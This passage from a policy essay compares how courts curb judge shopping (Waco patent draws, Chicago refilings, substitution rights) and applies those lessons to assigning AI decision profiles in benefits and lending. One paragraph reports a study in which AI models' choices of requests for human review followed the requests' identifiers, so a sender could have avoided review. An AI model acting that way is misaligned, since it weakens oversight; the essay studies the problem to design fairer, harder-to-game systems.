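The 2024 policy would also not cover some disputes that matter nationally. Talking Points Memo's *Big Round of New Trump Administration Smackdowns From Federal Judges* reports that the department went to O'Connor to enforce a subpoena for a Rhode Island hospital's records on gender-affirming care for young people, and that O'Connor granted the request the same day. A federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the subpoena. A request for one hospital's records is probably not a suit about nationwide enforcement of a law, so even a court that followed the policy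 could have let the department choose the judge.

Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) presents the main study of whether the 2024 policy has worked. Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman examined challenges to immigration policies under Presidents Biden and Trump. They found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservative ones shopped for individual judges. On limited evidence, they conclude that the 2024 policy has been ineffective, and so has *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricted judges' power to block a policy for everyone instead of just the people suing.

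Klerman and Klerman recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance. As an invented example, suppose half of all federal judges would favour a plaintiff, but eight of the 11 in one district would. Filing in the right single-judge division guarantees a favourable judge. A district-wide draw lowers the chance to 73%, and a nationwide draw lowers it to 50%. Under a district-wide rule, liberal plaintiffs could also still choose districts where most judges were sympathetic.

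Congress could impose a rule on reluctant courts, and members of both parties have introduced bills. A 2023 bill would cap any judge's chance of receiving a particular case at 25%. This would keep the effective number of judges for each filing at four or more, but plaintiffs could still choose among districts. Bublé (2026) reports that court observers doubted a Republican senator's July 2026 bill would make much difference.

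### Spreading Waco's patent cases among twelve judges

The best evidence that a wider draw can reduce judge shopping comes from Waco. In July 2022 the Western District of Texas stopped giving every new Waco patent case to Judge Alan Albright and began drawing a judge from a list of twelve. In *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) compared monthly patent filings in the district with those in other federal courts from July 2017 to October 2023, to separate the effect of the change from any national decline in patent suits. They left out suits related to earlier ones because those bypassed the draw.

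Albright's share of new, unrelated Waco cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%. The district had been receiving 76 new patent suits a month, and the order reduced this by about 54, or 71%. Filings fell immediately, while those in a comparison group built from ten other popular patent courts stayed roughly level. Most patent owners who had sued in Waco stopped filing there.

Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear sign that the missing suits had moved. Filings elsewhere over patents that had featured in Waco cases did not noticeably rise by October 2023. Their model offers an explanation. A patent owner's expected gain from taking a case to trial is

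$$\pi = \omega W - (1-\omega)\,\mu N - c$$

Here *ω* is the chance of winning, *W* is the award and *c* is the owner's legal costs. If the owner loses, the court may also, with probability *μ*, declare the patent invalid, which would cost the owner *N* in future licence fees.

With the paper's illustrative values scaled to a $1 million award, a patent owner has a 50% chance of winning, pays $250,000 in costs and would lose $2 million in future fees if the patent were invalidated. If the owner loses the suit, the chance of invalidation is 12.5% with Albright and 25% with other judges. The owner can then expect to gain $125,000 with Albright and nothing with anyone else. A one-in-ten chance of Albright reduces the expected gain to $12,500. At the same odds, an owner with $2.2 million in fees at stake would expect to lose $11,250 and so would have no reason to sue. Random assignment can therefore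 stop a suit that was worthwhile only before one judge, instead of sending it to another court.

The study also compared judges using only the randomly assigned cases, so patent owners' choices couldn't distort the comparison. Albright scheduled trials 162 days earlier on average than the district's other judges, though only 15 cases had a trial date. An early trial can help a patent owner, because the Patent Office may refuse to review a patent if the trial would finish first. Two of the three authors acknowledge funding from a trade association for computer and communications companies, which patent owners often sue.

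Bloomberg Law's earlier report, *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* (2023), found only a modest downturn in the district's patent filings in the second half of 2022. Its finding may differ from that of Ganglmair and colleagues because they excluded related cases, which plaintiffs kept filing in large numbers after the order.

### The exception for related cases

Courts commonly send a new case to the judge who already has a closely related one. This saves a second judge from learning the same facts and makes conflicting rulings less likely. It can also stop a plaintiff from refiling a case to get a different judge, because the refiled case goes back to the first one. But a party that likes the earlier judge can use the same rule to get that judge again.

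In Waco, a patent owner with an earlier case before Albright could get him again by suing another company over the same patent. Ganglmair and colleagues quote a docket entry of 28 December 2022 showing that the court assigned Cedar Lane Technologies' suit against Zenitel Group directly to Albright because of earlier cases with the same plaintiff and patent. Cedar Lane may have had an ordinary reason to sue Zenitel, but the court did not assign the case at random.

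Many cases seem to have taken this route. The law firm Goodwin (2023) found that Albright received between 36% and 65% of Waco's patent cases each month in the first seven months after the order. An even draw among twelve judges would have given him about 8%. If Albright received every related case and 11% of unrelated ones, related cases made up roughly 28% to 61% of Waco's patent cases each month.

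The exception should have mattered less as old cases ended, but the district didn't wait. In May 2024, it began requiring parties who wanted the same judge for their cases to give sufficient legal and factual reasons, according to RPX's *East Texas Stayed in First Place in Q1, Trailed by Delaware* (2025).

Both sides can try to use the exception. In October 2026 the Justice Department sued California to stop it from counting the ballots of suspected noncitizens. RedState's *DOJ's CA Noncitizen Voting Case Moves From Trump-Appointed Judge to Fierce Critic* (2026) reports that the department told the court its suit was related to an earlier case before Judge Mark Scarsi. California disagreed and named a different case, in which Judge David Carter had dismissed the department's demand for the state's voter rolls. The suit first went to a third judge, John Holcomb, and then to Carter within a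 day.

The court's rules treat cases as related if they arise from closely related events, raise substantially similar questions or would duplicate much work if different judges heard them. RedState, a conservative site, argues that the two suits differ too much, since one sought records and the other concerns which ballots count. California could reply that both involve the same parties and the state's list of voters. Under the court's procedure, the judge with the earlier case decides whether to accept the new one, so Carter had a say in the dispute over his own assignment.

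### Where the patent cases went

The Waco order didn't apply to the district's other divisions. One week after it took effect, Judge David Counts, the only district judge in Midland-Odessa, adopted rules for patent cases based largely on Albright's. RPX's *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright’s Playbook* (2025) reports that Counts overtook Albright in mid-2024. By early 2025 Counts had 6% of the nation's new patent cases, the second-largest share of any judge, while Albright had 2%. Ganglmair and colleagues could not have detected most of this, because their data ended in October 2023.

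Patent owners who filed in Marshall, in the Eastern District of Texas, could be nearly as certain of their judge. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* reports that a January 2023 order gave Judge Rodney Gilstrap 90% of the civil cases filed there. The table compares the options for a patent owner who wanted a known judge.

| Where the owner filed | Judge the owner could expect | Chance of getting that judge |
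|---|---|---|
| Waco, before July 2022 | Albright | 100% |
| Waco, after the order, with no related case | Albright | 11% |
| Midland-Odessa | Counts | Close to 100% |
| Marshall, from January 2023 | Gilstrap | 90% |

*Judge Gilstrap Again the King of Patent Litigation* (Curriden, 2025) reports that Gilstrap received 795 new patent suits in 2024, six times as many as any other judge. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) reports that he had 19% of the national total in 2025. At Albright's peak, Waco received about a quarter of the national total.

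Some of this growth was unrelated to Waco. Companies that make money mainly by enforcing patents also left Delaware after its chief judge's disclosure orders, and RPX links the Eastern District's recovery to those orders as well as the change in Waco. Patent litigation was mostly declining nationwide, so Gilstrap's share could rise even if he received few additional cases.

The Waco order probably prevented many suits and moved some of the rest. Counts's 6% is much smaller than the share Albright lost, which fits the finding that many patent owners stopped suing. But owners who still wanted a predictable judge could find one by filing in a different town. Albright moved to the Austin division, where the order didn't apply. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) reports that by April 2026, three Texas judges in other single-judge divisions were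 receiving more patent cases than Albright, who was about to leave the bench.

### A larger pool for New York bankruptcies

New York's bankruptcy court made a similar change in December 2021, when it began drawing judges for large Chapter 11 cases from a bigger pool. Companies that filed in White Plains could no longer be sure of getting Judge Robert Drain. The Eastern District of Virginia also changed its rules, which made Richmond's two-judge panel less attractive.

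These changes removed two popular ways of choosing a judge, but courts continued to compete. *Chapter 11 ‘Corruption’ Critic Exits as Forum Shoppers Shift* (Strom, 2023) reports Lynn LoPucki's view that the competition was now mainly between Houston and Delaware, and that narrowing it to two courts "does not solve anything".

New York is a weaker test than Waco. Drain retired in 2022, soon after the rule changed, so companies would have stopped filing in White Plains to get him anyway. New York had also been losing large cases to other courts for several years. A bankrupt company can't always respond as patent owners did, because it may need court protection wherever it can get it. Widening one court's pool of judges would probably move more bankruptcies to other courts than it would prevent.

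### Drawing again in Chicago

Random assignment offers little protection if a plaintiff can reject the assigned judge. In Chicago's federal court, brand owners often sue dozens or hundreds of online sellers in one case, naming them in an attachment called Schedule A. The judges disagree about whether unrelated sellers can be sued together, and a brand owner learns which judge it has only after filing.

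In *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, Fackrell calls one way around random assignment "defendant pinching". A brand owner sues a long list of sellers and waits to see which judge it gets. If it doesn't like the judge, it drops all but one seller from the case and sues the others again in a new case, with a new randomly assigned judge. It can repeat this until it gets a judge it likes. Fackrell compares this to a roulette player who reduces a bet after learning where the ball will land.

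Each attempt is cheap. The docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. United States Department of Justice* (2026) page records a $405 filing fee for Texas's June 2026 suit. If a quarter of judges were willing to hear mass suits, a brand owner would need four filings on average, costing $1,620 in fees. With 74 sellers in the suit, that is about $22 per seller. Lawyers would also charge for their time, but they can reuse most of the paperwork.

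The ABA Journal's *Federal judge warns law firm that 'judge shopping ain't a thing here'* describes lawyers who dropped 213 of 218 defendants, sued the same 213 again and initially got a new judge. Judge Steven Seeger later reprimanded them. Bloomberg Law's *Ugg Maker, Lawyers Accused of Brazen Trade-Dress Judge Shopping* (2026) reports a Chinese footwear company's similar accusation that the maker of Ugg boots sued 75 companies, dropped 74 after seeing who the judge was, sued those 74 again and then dropped 73 after seeing who the new judge was.

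Some plaintiffs say they are only complying with judges' different views about who can be sued together. Plaintiffs do need some way to pursue the sellers that a judge won't allow in the first case, but that would justify suing each seller separately rather than filing another mass suit before a different judge.

Judges have begun to impose penalties for judge shopping. Marshall Amplification sued nine sellers and dropped eight when the case went to Judge John Blakey. It had named the same group in three earlier cases before other judges, according to Leydig (2026). Blakey called this a wilful abuse of the judicial process and dismissed the case with prejudice, which normally prevents a plaintiff from bringing the same claims again. *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the dismissal, the only penalty,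 will deter hardly anyone.

Judge John Tharp went further in a case where the plaintiff had evaded an unfavourable ruling by using another court. He dismissed the claims against the overlapping defendants with prejudice and ordered the plaintiff to pay legal fees. *SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping* (2025), on Goldman's blog, predicted that the fees would reach tens of thousands of dollars. Tharp reasoned that deterrence had to be strong because the practice is hard to detect across several courts and defendants rarely appear in court to complain about it.

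If judges caught one refiling in ten and each successful refiling was worth $5,000, the penalty would have to exceed $45,000 to make refiling unprofitable, because the nine successes would bring in that much. Catching more refilings would allow smaller penalties. In Florida, a plaintiff dropped a case and sued the same 102 sellers again two days later without telling the court that the suits were related. *Court “Sanctions” SAD Scheme Judge Shopping* (2025), on Goldman's blog, notes that the second judge recognised the overlap, but the opinion doesn't explain how. A court that automatically compared the names in new and old cases wouldn't have to rely on a judge happening to notice.

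Fackrell reports that some plaintiffs in Chicago have since begun to drop all but one defendant, wait a while and then drop the last one too. Courts seal many of these files, so it isn't clear whether or how the plaintiffs sue again, though Fackrell would be surprised if they didn't. Closing the first case completely might make it harder for a judge to connect it with a later one.

Some brand owners have also started filing in New Jersey as Chicago's judges have become stricter. New Jersey's chief federal judge responded in September 2025 with strict rules for Schedule A cases, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). As with patents, a court could make itself less attractive to plaintiffs, but it couldn't stop them from filing in another court.

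### The right to reject one judge

Several US states, including California, Illinois and Wisconsin, give litigants a right of substitution, which lets a party reject one judge without having to prove bias. The party can't choose the replacement.

If a court has ten judges, each equally likely to get a case, a plaintiff who wants a particular judge has a 10% chance of getting that judge. If the plaintiff can reject the first judge and draw from the other nine, the chance rises to 20% (10% + 90% × 1/9). Before the order, a patent owner who filed in Waco had a 100% chance of getting the judge they wanted.

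The right to reject a judge is more useful for avoiding a particular judge than for getting a favourite. If five of the ten judges favour the plaintiff and only the plaintiff can reject one, the chance of a favourable judge rises from 50% to 78%. If the defendant can also reject one, it returns to 50%. Limiting each side to one rejection also prevents the repeated draws seen in Chicago.

This is a modest version of the remedy in *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping*. The paper argues that reforms in particular courts or areas of law won't end judge shopping, so both parties should have some influence over the choice of judge. This version works only when the two sides want different judges. When Texas and the Justice Department agreed on the result, neither would have rejected O'Connor.

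The pool of judges also has to be reasonably large. With only two judges, a party that can reject one is certain to get the other unless its opponent has the same right. A company or prosecutor's office that appears often could also reject the same judge every time, while someone with a single case can do so only once.

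## Assignment rules for AI profiles, tested against each way of shopping

Litigants got around the courts' rules mainly by filing again, finding an exception or going to another court. Unlike a court, an agency that runs AI profiles can send the same file to the same profile every time, or have all its profiles read every file, at little cost. These options would stop only some kinds of persona shopping.

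The table compares seven assignment rules for the invented agency whose five profiles have pass marks from 30 to 70. "Works" means the move can get somebody a more favourable profile or panel. The entries are reasoned predictions, because nobody is known to have tested these rules on AI value profiles.

| Assignment rule | Choosing openly | Resubmitting | Altering or splitting the case | Opening new accounts | Changing provider or model version |
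|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Works | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Works |
| New random profile for each query | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Fixed per applicant | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works unless the agency verifies identity | Works |
| Fixed per operator | Fails for operators, but applicants can choose an operator | Fails | Fails | Works for operators | Works |
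| Fixed per case, by a secret calculation | Fails | Fails | Works if it changes the recorded facts | Fails if the calculation ignores the account | Works |
| Random, with the profile's identity withheld | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Panel of three, drawn by lot for each submission | Fails | Works less well | Works less well | Works less well | Works |

### A new draw every time

If the agency draws a new random profile for each query, applicants can't choose one, and each profile is used for a fifth of the submissions. But applicants can try again with a new profile after a refusal, which in the worked example raised the chance of approval from 60% to 93.6%. The rule could also make a single decision incoherent, since an AI may need several queries to handle one file. It might excuse a late form under one profile, then hold it against the same claimant under another when calculating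 the payment.

Withholding the profile's identity doesn't stop resubmission either. It makes it harder to learn which profiles are lenient, but the text of a decision may reveal its source. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five AI models. It identified the model behind a new text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and was still right over 90% of the time after another model had reworded or translated the texts. Accuracy was lower for telling apart four sizes of one model, at 59.8% compared with 25% for guessing.

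Those models date from 2024, and five profiles built on the same model might write very similarly. But the reasons given for their decisions would still distinguish them. If a refusal rests on a missed deadline despite strong medical evidence, the applicant can infer that the profile puts deadlines first. The agency could hide the profile by giving no reasons, but then applicants would struggle to contest its decisions.

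Whichever rule it uses, the agency should make random draws with ordinary software, not an AI model. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to select about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. GPT-6 Sol came close to the right rate, but its choices depended predictably on the requests' identifiers, so a sender who controlled the identifiers could have avoided review. The other three selected few requests or none. When each request came with a random number, each model followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases.

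### Tying the profile to a person or a business

If each applicant keeps the profile they were first assigned, they can't get a different profile by resubmitting or rewriting a claim. But this only works if the agency can recognize returning applicants. When an account requires only an email address, an applicant can open another and have a profile drawn again. An agency that checks passports can prevent this for individuals, but a business can still form a new company, as bankrupt corporate groups did to file in the courts they wanted.

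This rule also concentrates bad luck. Suppose everyone makes five claims over a lifetime, each scoring 55. If people keep the same profile for life, 40% of them lose all five claims and the rest win all five. If every claim gets its own random profile, only about 1% of people lose all five (0.4⁵).

Fixing the profile per operator stops applicants from shopping within an operator, because everyone who applies there faces the same profile. But a national benefits agency is a single operator, so it would have one profile and no spread. Where there are many operators, as in lending, applicants can still look for a lenient one.

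Operators can also look for a strict profile by opening more accounts. If each account is randomly assigned one of five equally likely profiles, a lender with ten accounts has an 89% chance of getting the strictest profile on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It could then send every loan application through that account. To prevent this, the AI provider would have to check who owns each account and treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one operator.

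### Tying the profile to the case

The agency could instead calculate the profile from the case itself:

$$k = 1 + \big(H(s, x) \bmod 5\big)$$

Here *x* is the recorded facts of the case, *s* is a secret number, and *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The remainder after dividing that number by 5 determines the profile *k*, from 1 to 5. Each profile gets about a fifth of a large set of different cases.

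The same facts always lead to the same profile, so resubmitting an unchanged claim achieves nothing. Opening another account doesn't help either, as long as *x* leaves out the account details. The number *s* has to be secret because applicants could otherwise run the calculation themselves on several versions of a claim and submit one that leads to a lenient profile.

Computer scientists developed a similar method for classifiers that decide partly at random. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how to replace such a classifier with a fixed one that gives similar results overall. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) explains that a random classifier is vulnerable to repeated attempts. Even if it is right 99% of the time on each case, someone who tries a few hundred times will probably get a wrong answer.

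The drawback of hashing is that a tiny change in the facts produces an unrelated number. An applicant refused with a score of 55 might add a doctor's letter that leaves the score unchanged. If the agency records the letter as a new fact, the application gets a new draw and a 60% chance of approval. Hashing can also give similar people different decisions. For two neighbours whose files differ only in their dates of birth, this could happen 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues proved that ordinary hashing can treat similar cases almost as inconsistently as a coin toss does.

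One alternative they analysed is a single random threshold for everybody. In the five-profile example, this would mean drawing one profile to decide all the agency's cases. Applicants with the same score would get the same decision, and nobody could shop. But the agency would approve from 30% to 70% of applications depending on the draw, and only one profile would be in use.

Their compromise is locality-sensitive hashing, a method that usually gives similar inputs the same number. If two cases each have a chance *p* of approval, the probability that they get different decisions is approximately

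$$2p(1-p)\,d$$

The distance *d* runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for completely different ones. With *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.1, the two neighbours would get different decisions 4.8% of the time instead of 48%. A refused applicant who made an equally small change would have a 6% chance of approval instead of 60%, because the altered case would return to the same profile nine times out of ten.

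Somebody still has to define the distance. If it depends heavily on wording, a reworded claim will count as a new case. Facts that the agency can verify and the applicant can't easily change, such as the date of an injury, would be safer. But the more the agency relies on such facts, the more the rule resembles fixed assignment per applicant, because a person's verified details barely change from one claim to the next.

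A claimant could also shop for a profile by splitting a case. A contractor owed $9,000 under one contract could first claim only $500. After an approval, the contractor could claim the other $8,500 and ask for the same profile because the claims are related. After a refusal, the contractor could try a different $500. Brand owners in Chicago did something similar with their lists of online sellers. The agency could prevent this by calculating the profile from the contract instead of the invoice, so that all claims under the contract go to the same profile.

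### Panels and the spread they remove

A panel of several profiles could decide each case by majority vote. The table shows the chance of approval in the five-profile example when the agency draws one profile, draws three different profiles or uses all five.

| Score | One profile | Three profiles | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 45 | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 55 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
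| 65 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the five profiles would approve the application that scores 55. Of the ten possible three-profile panels, six include two of the approving profiles and one includes all three, so seven panels approve the application.

The agency approves half of all applications in every column, but larger panels push each application's chance towards 0% or 100%. When all five profiles vote, resubmitting an application is pointless, because the same profiles read it each time. But this panel always decides as the middle profile would, so it stops shopping by removing the spread that the designer assigned the profiles to preserve. An agency that accepts this could get the same decisions from the middle profile alone, at lower cost.

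A panel of three keeps some of the spread but also some of the reward for resubmitting. If applicants could make up to three attempts, each with a new panel, the agency would approve 56% of applications, against 62% if it drew one profile at a time. The agency could stop plain resubmission by using the secret calculation to fix each case's panel. But an application that scores 35 would never succeed, even though one of the five profiles would approve it.

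Giving reasons is also harder for a panel. If one profile excuses a late form because the need is great and another because the delay was short, they agree on the result but not on the reason. The agency would have to publish each profile's reasons or write a joint explanation that might not match any profile's actual reasons.

### How panels of AI judges perform

Researchers have tested panels of AI models mostly on questions for which they had a reference answer. Adding models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula estimates how many independent votes they are worth:

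$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Unlike the effective number of profiles, this number measures how independent the judges' errors are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five models would have been equivalent to almost two. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, whereas independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% on that dataset and beat the panel on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

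Newer models are more accurate but can be more alike in their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two AI answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models worth about 1.4 independent votes. A larger panel of six leading models and five small open ones was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right slightly less often (91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three-model panel). On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

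Panels can also make judgments slightly more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges contradicted themselves, for example by changing their preference when two answers swapped places. Panels of three models were 2% to 15% more consistent than their best member. Letting several copies of one model debate before deciding usually made judgments less consistent, and in one test inconsistency more than doubled.

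Assigned diversity also needs minority views, and existing models may not supply them. In Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three human examiners and 26 AI models graded answers to a Thai bar exam. The examiners disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a situation the grading rules didn't cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 marks out of ten, and the third gave 1 or 2.

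Twenty-two of the 26 models graded close to the two lenient examiners. Three fell in between, and one came near the strict examiner's marks, but not consistently. A candidate assigned an examiner at random would get the strict one a third of the time, but a candidate assigned one of the 26 models at random would almost never be graded that strictly. The disagreement concerned only five answers and one strict examiner, so it shows that existing models can miss a minority view but not how often they do. A designer who wanted to include that view would probably have to build a profile for it.

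### Approved lists and challenges

The Wolters Kluwer article on Lemon's customer disputes suggests borrowing safeguards from human arbitration. Institutions could keep lists of approved models, record which model and version decided each case, and let parties challenge a model whose known leanings suggest an imbalance. The panels it proposes might have dozens of models, like the large juries that ancient Athens chose by lot.

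An approved list can exclude defective models, but the outcome also depends on who chooses from it. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines roughly 5,000 disputes between US consumers and financial advisers. The two sides receive the same random list of arbitrators, and each can strike some of the names. Arbitrators friendly to the industry were 50% more likely to be selected than those friendly to consumers, mainly because firms were better at striking names. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, neither kind of arbitrator would have had an advantage.

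Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so they also have a reason to favour the better-informed side. Egan and colleagues modelled this competition and estimated that selecting arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 40% of the increase would come from removing the pressure on the whole pool to favour firms. In the model, giving each side more strikes would hurt uninformed consumers, although reformers had proposed it to help them.

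The same problem could arise with AI profiles. In the earlier arbitration example, both parties knew the pass marks, so after each struck two profiles, the middle one always remained. If a company knew them and its customer didn't, the company would strike the two most lenient, and the customer might strike two of the other three at random. The average approval rate would then fall from 50% to 40%. A random draw from the approved list would give neither side this advantage.

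Challenges carry a similar risk. If applicants could disqualify a profile for its known strictness, they could remove the two strictest profiles, and the average approval rate would rise to 60%. If operators could also remove the two most lenient, only the middle profile would be left. Parties should therefore be able to challenge a profile for misreading evidence, treating a group unfairly or departing from its published priorities, but not for having those priorities. Organisations that represent applicants should also be able to bring challenges, since one person usually sees too few decisions to notice a pattern.

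The article discusses whether large panels would make challenges unnecessary. Such panels can cancel out differences between models' leanings, but not a leaning that most of the pool shares. A panel of ChatGPT 5.5 and the two Claude versions would have ruled for Lemon's customers in only four to seven of the 99 disputes. The two Claude versions agreed on a customer win in four cases, and ChatGPT sided with customers in three, so it could have added at most three more. Opus 4.7 alone ruled for customers 14 times.

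### What to disclose, and when

Applicants need to know which profile decided their case if they want to contest the decision or check that the profile followed its published priorities, but shoppers can use the same information to find a favourable profile. Choosing when to disclose the information can reduce this conflict.

Before any applications arrive, the agency could publish each profile's priorities, its share of cases and the facts that determine the assignment, keeping only the number *s* secret. After each decision, it would tell the applicant which profile and model version decided the case and why. The record should also include the model's settings and any past cases it was given, since these can change decisions.

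Late disclosure works best when the profile is fixed per case. An applicant who learns that a strict profile refused the claim can't get a different one by moving the claim elsewhere in the agency, and learning which profiles decided other people's cases doesn't help to predict the next assignment. If the profile is fixed per applicant or per operator, a single disclosure reveals what to expect in every later case. Anyone with an unwelcome profile would then have a reason to open a new account.

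Secrecy also lets the agency cheat. An employee who could change *s* after seeing a case could send that case to a profile of their choice. An independent auditor should therefore hold a copy of *s* from the start and recompute a sample of the assignments.

Checking only the results would not be enough. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who can see what a provider's models do but can't look inside them. The paper proves that an incentive scheme can keep out every provider that breaks a rule and admit every provider that follows it only if every random mixture of rule-breaking models also breaks the rule. A requirement to approve exactly 50% of applications doesn't meet this condition. A provider could handle half the applications with a profile that approves 30% and the rest with one that approves 70%, which would give 50% overall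 without using any of the three middle profiles.

A minimum approval rate doesn't have this weakness, because mixing two models that fall below the minimum can't produce a result above it. But an auditor can learn little about the spread of profiles from a minimum. To check the spread, the auditor would need to see the assignment code or at least compare approval rates at different scores. At a score of 35, the mixture of two extreme profiles would approve half of the applications, while the published spread should approve only a fifth.

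### Moving to another provider

A provider can't enforce its assignment rule on customers who leave. In one hypothetical market, a provider assigns each of its five profiles to a fifth of its operators, and all the operators prefer strict decisions. A competitor then starts selling the strictest profile to anyone who wants it. If every operator with one of the three most lenient profiles switches to the competitor, the average approval rate across the market falls from 50% to 32%. The effective number of profiles drops from 5 to about 1.5, even though the first provider is still following its rule.

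An operator can also shop within one company if it can choose between an old version of a model and a new one, by testing both and keeping the stricter. The provider could prevent this by testing every profile on the same set of old files before an update, correcting any that had drifted, and moving all operators to the new version at once. Operators who need time to test an update for safety could reasonably object to a single switching date.

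To stop users from moving between providers, someone outside the providers would have to assign the profiles. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a comparable change in pollution audits. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay a private auditor each year. The rules already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and dishonest auditors could lose their licences. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit.

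For two years, half of 473 plants got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee, inspectors rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year they earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the plants assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come only from using different auditors.

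Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell how much random assignment contributed. Inspectors could also check an auditor's readings against a second measurement, but no measurement shows how much a late form should matter. Still, the experiment suggests that taking the choice away from the party being judged can work across a whole market when the payments and checks change too.

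A government could do something similar for its own agencies by buying from several AI providers through a common pool that assigns both the provider and the profile. Private lenders and insurers would probably need a legal requirement to join, because each could gain by staying out.

### The costs of assignment

Some applicants would lose under any of these rules because of the profile they drew. Applicants already face this kind of luck without assigned values. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a real admissions round at a selective US college in which a random draw determined which of two models' scores the admissions officers saw. The models were about equally accurate overall and had learned from slightly different past data, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. A different score doesn't necessarily change the final decision,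 but few applicants would have guessed that chance played any part in it.

People may accept an open lottery in some settings. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites surveys in which most scientists with doctorates supported some random selection in awarding research grants. It also cites work suggesting that lotteries can stop applicants from spending too much effort on proposals. Scientists' support is weak evidence that people claiming disability benefits would accept a lottery, because scientists can apply for other grants, while someone who loses a benefit may have no other income.

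Appeals are a particular difficulty because an appeal to a different profile is an officially approved re-draw. If every refused applicant could appeal once to one of the other four profiles, chosen at random, the agency would approve 60% of applications instead of 50%. An application that scores 55 would have a 90% chance of approval instead of 60%. To keep the planned proportions, the agency could limit appeals to mistakes of fact or procedure and return the corrected file to the same profile. But applicants who accept the facts and think the profile's priorities are unjust would then have no appeal. The agency could let a human reviewer overrule the profile in exceptional cases and publish how often this happens.

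Assignment also gives some people an AI that suits them badly. If personal advisers are randomly assigned one of five equally popular outlooks, only a fifth of users get the one they prefer. Operators may also have good reasons for wanting a particular profile. A children's hospital might need an AI that gives less weight to a patient's own wishes than an AI at an adult clinic would. A provider could allow exceptions for such cases, but if operators could approve their own, every insurer might claim a special need for the strictest profile.
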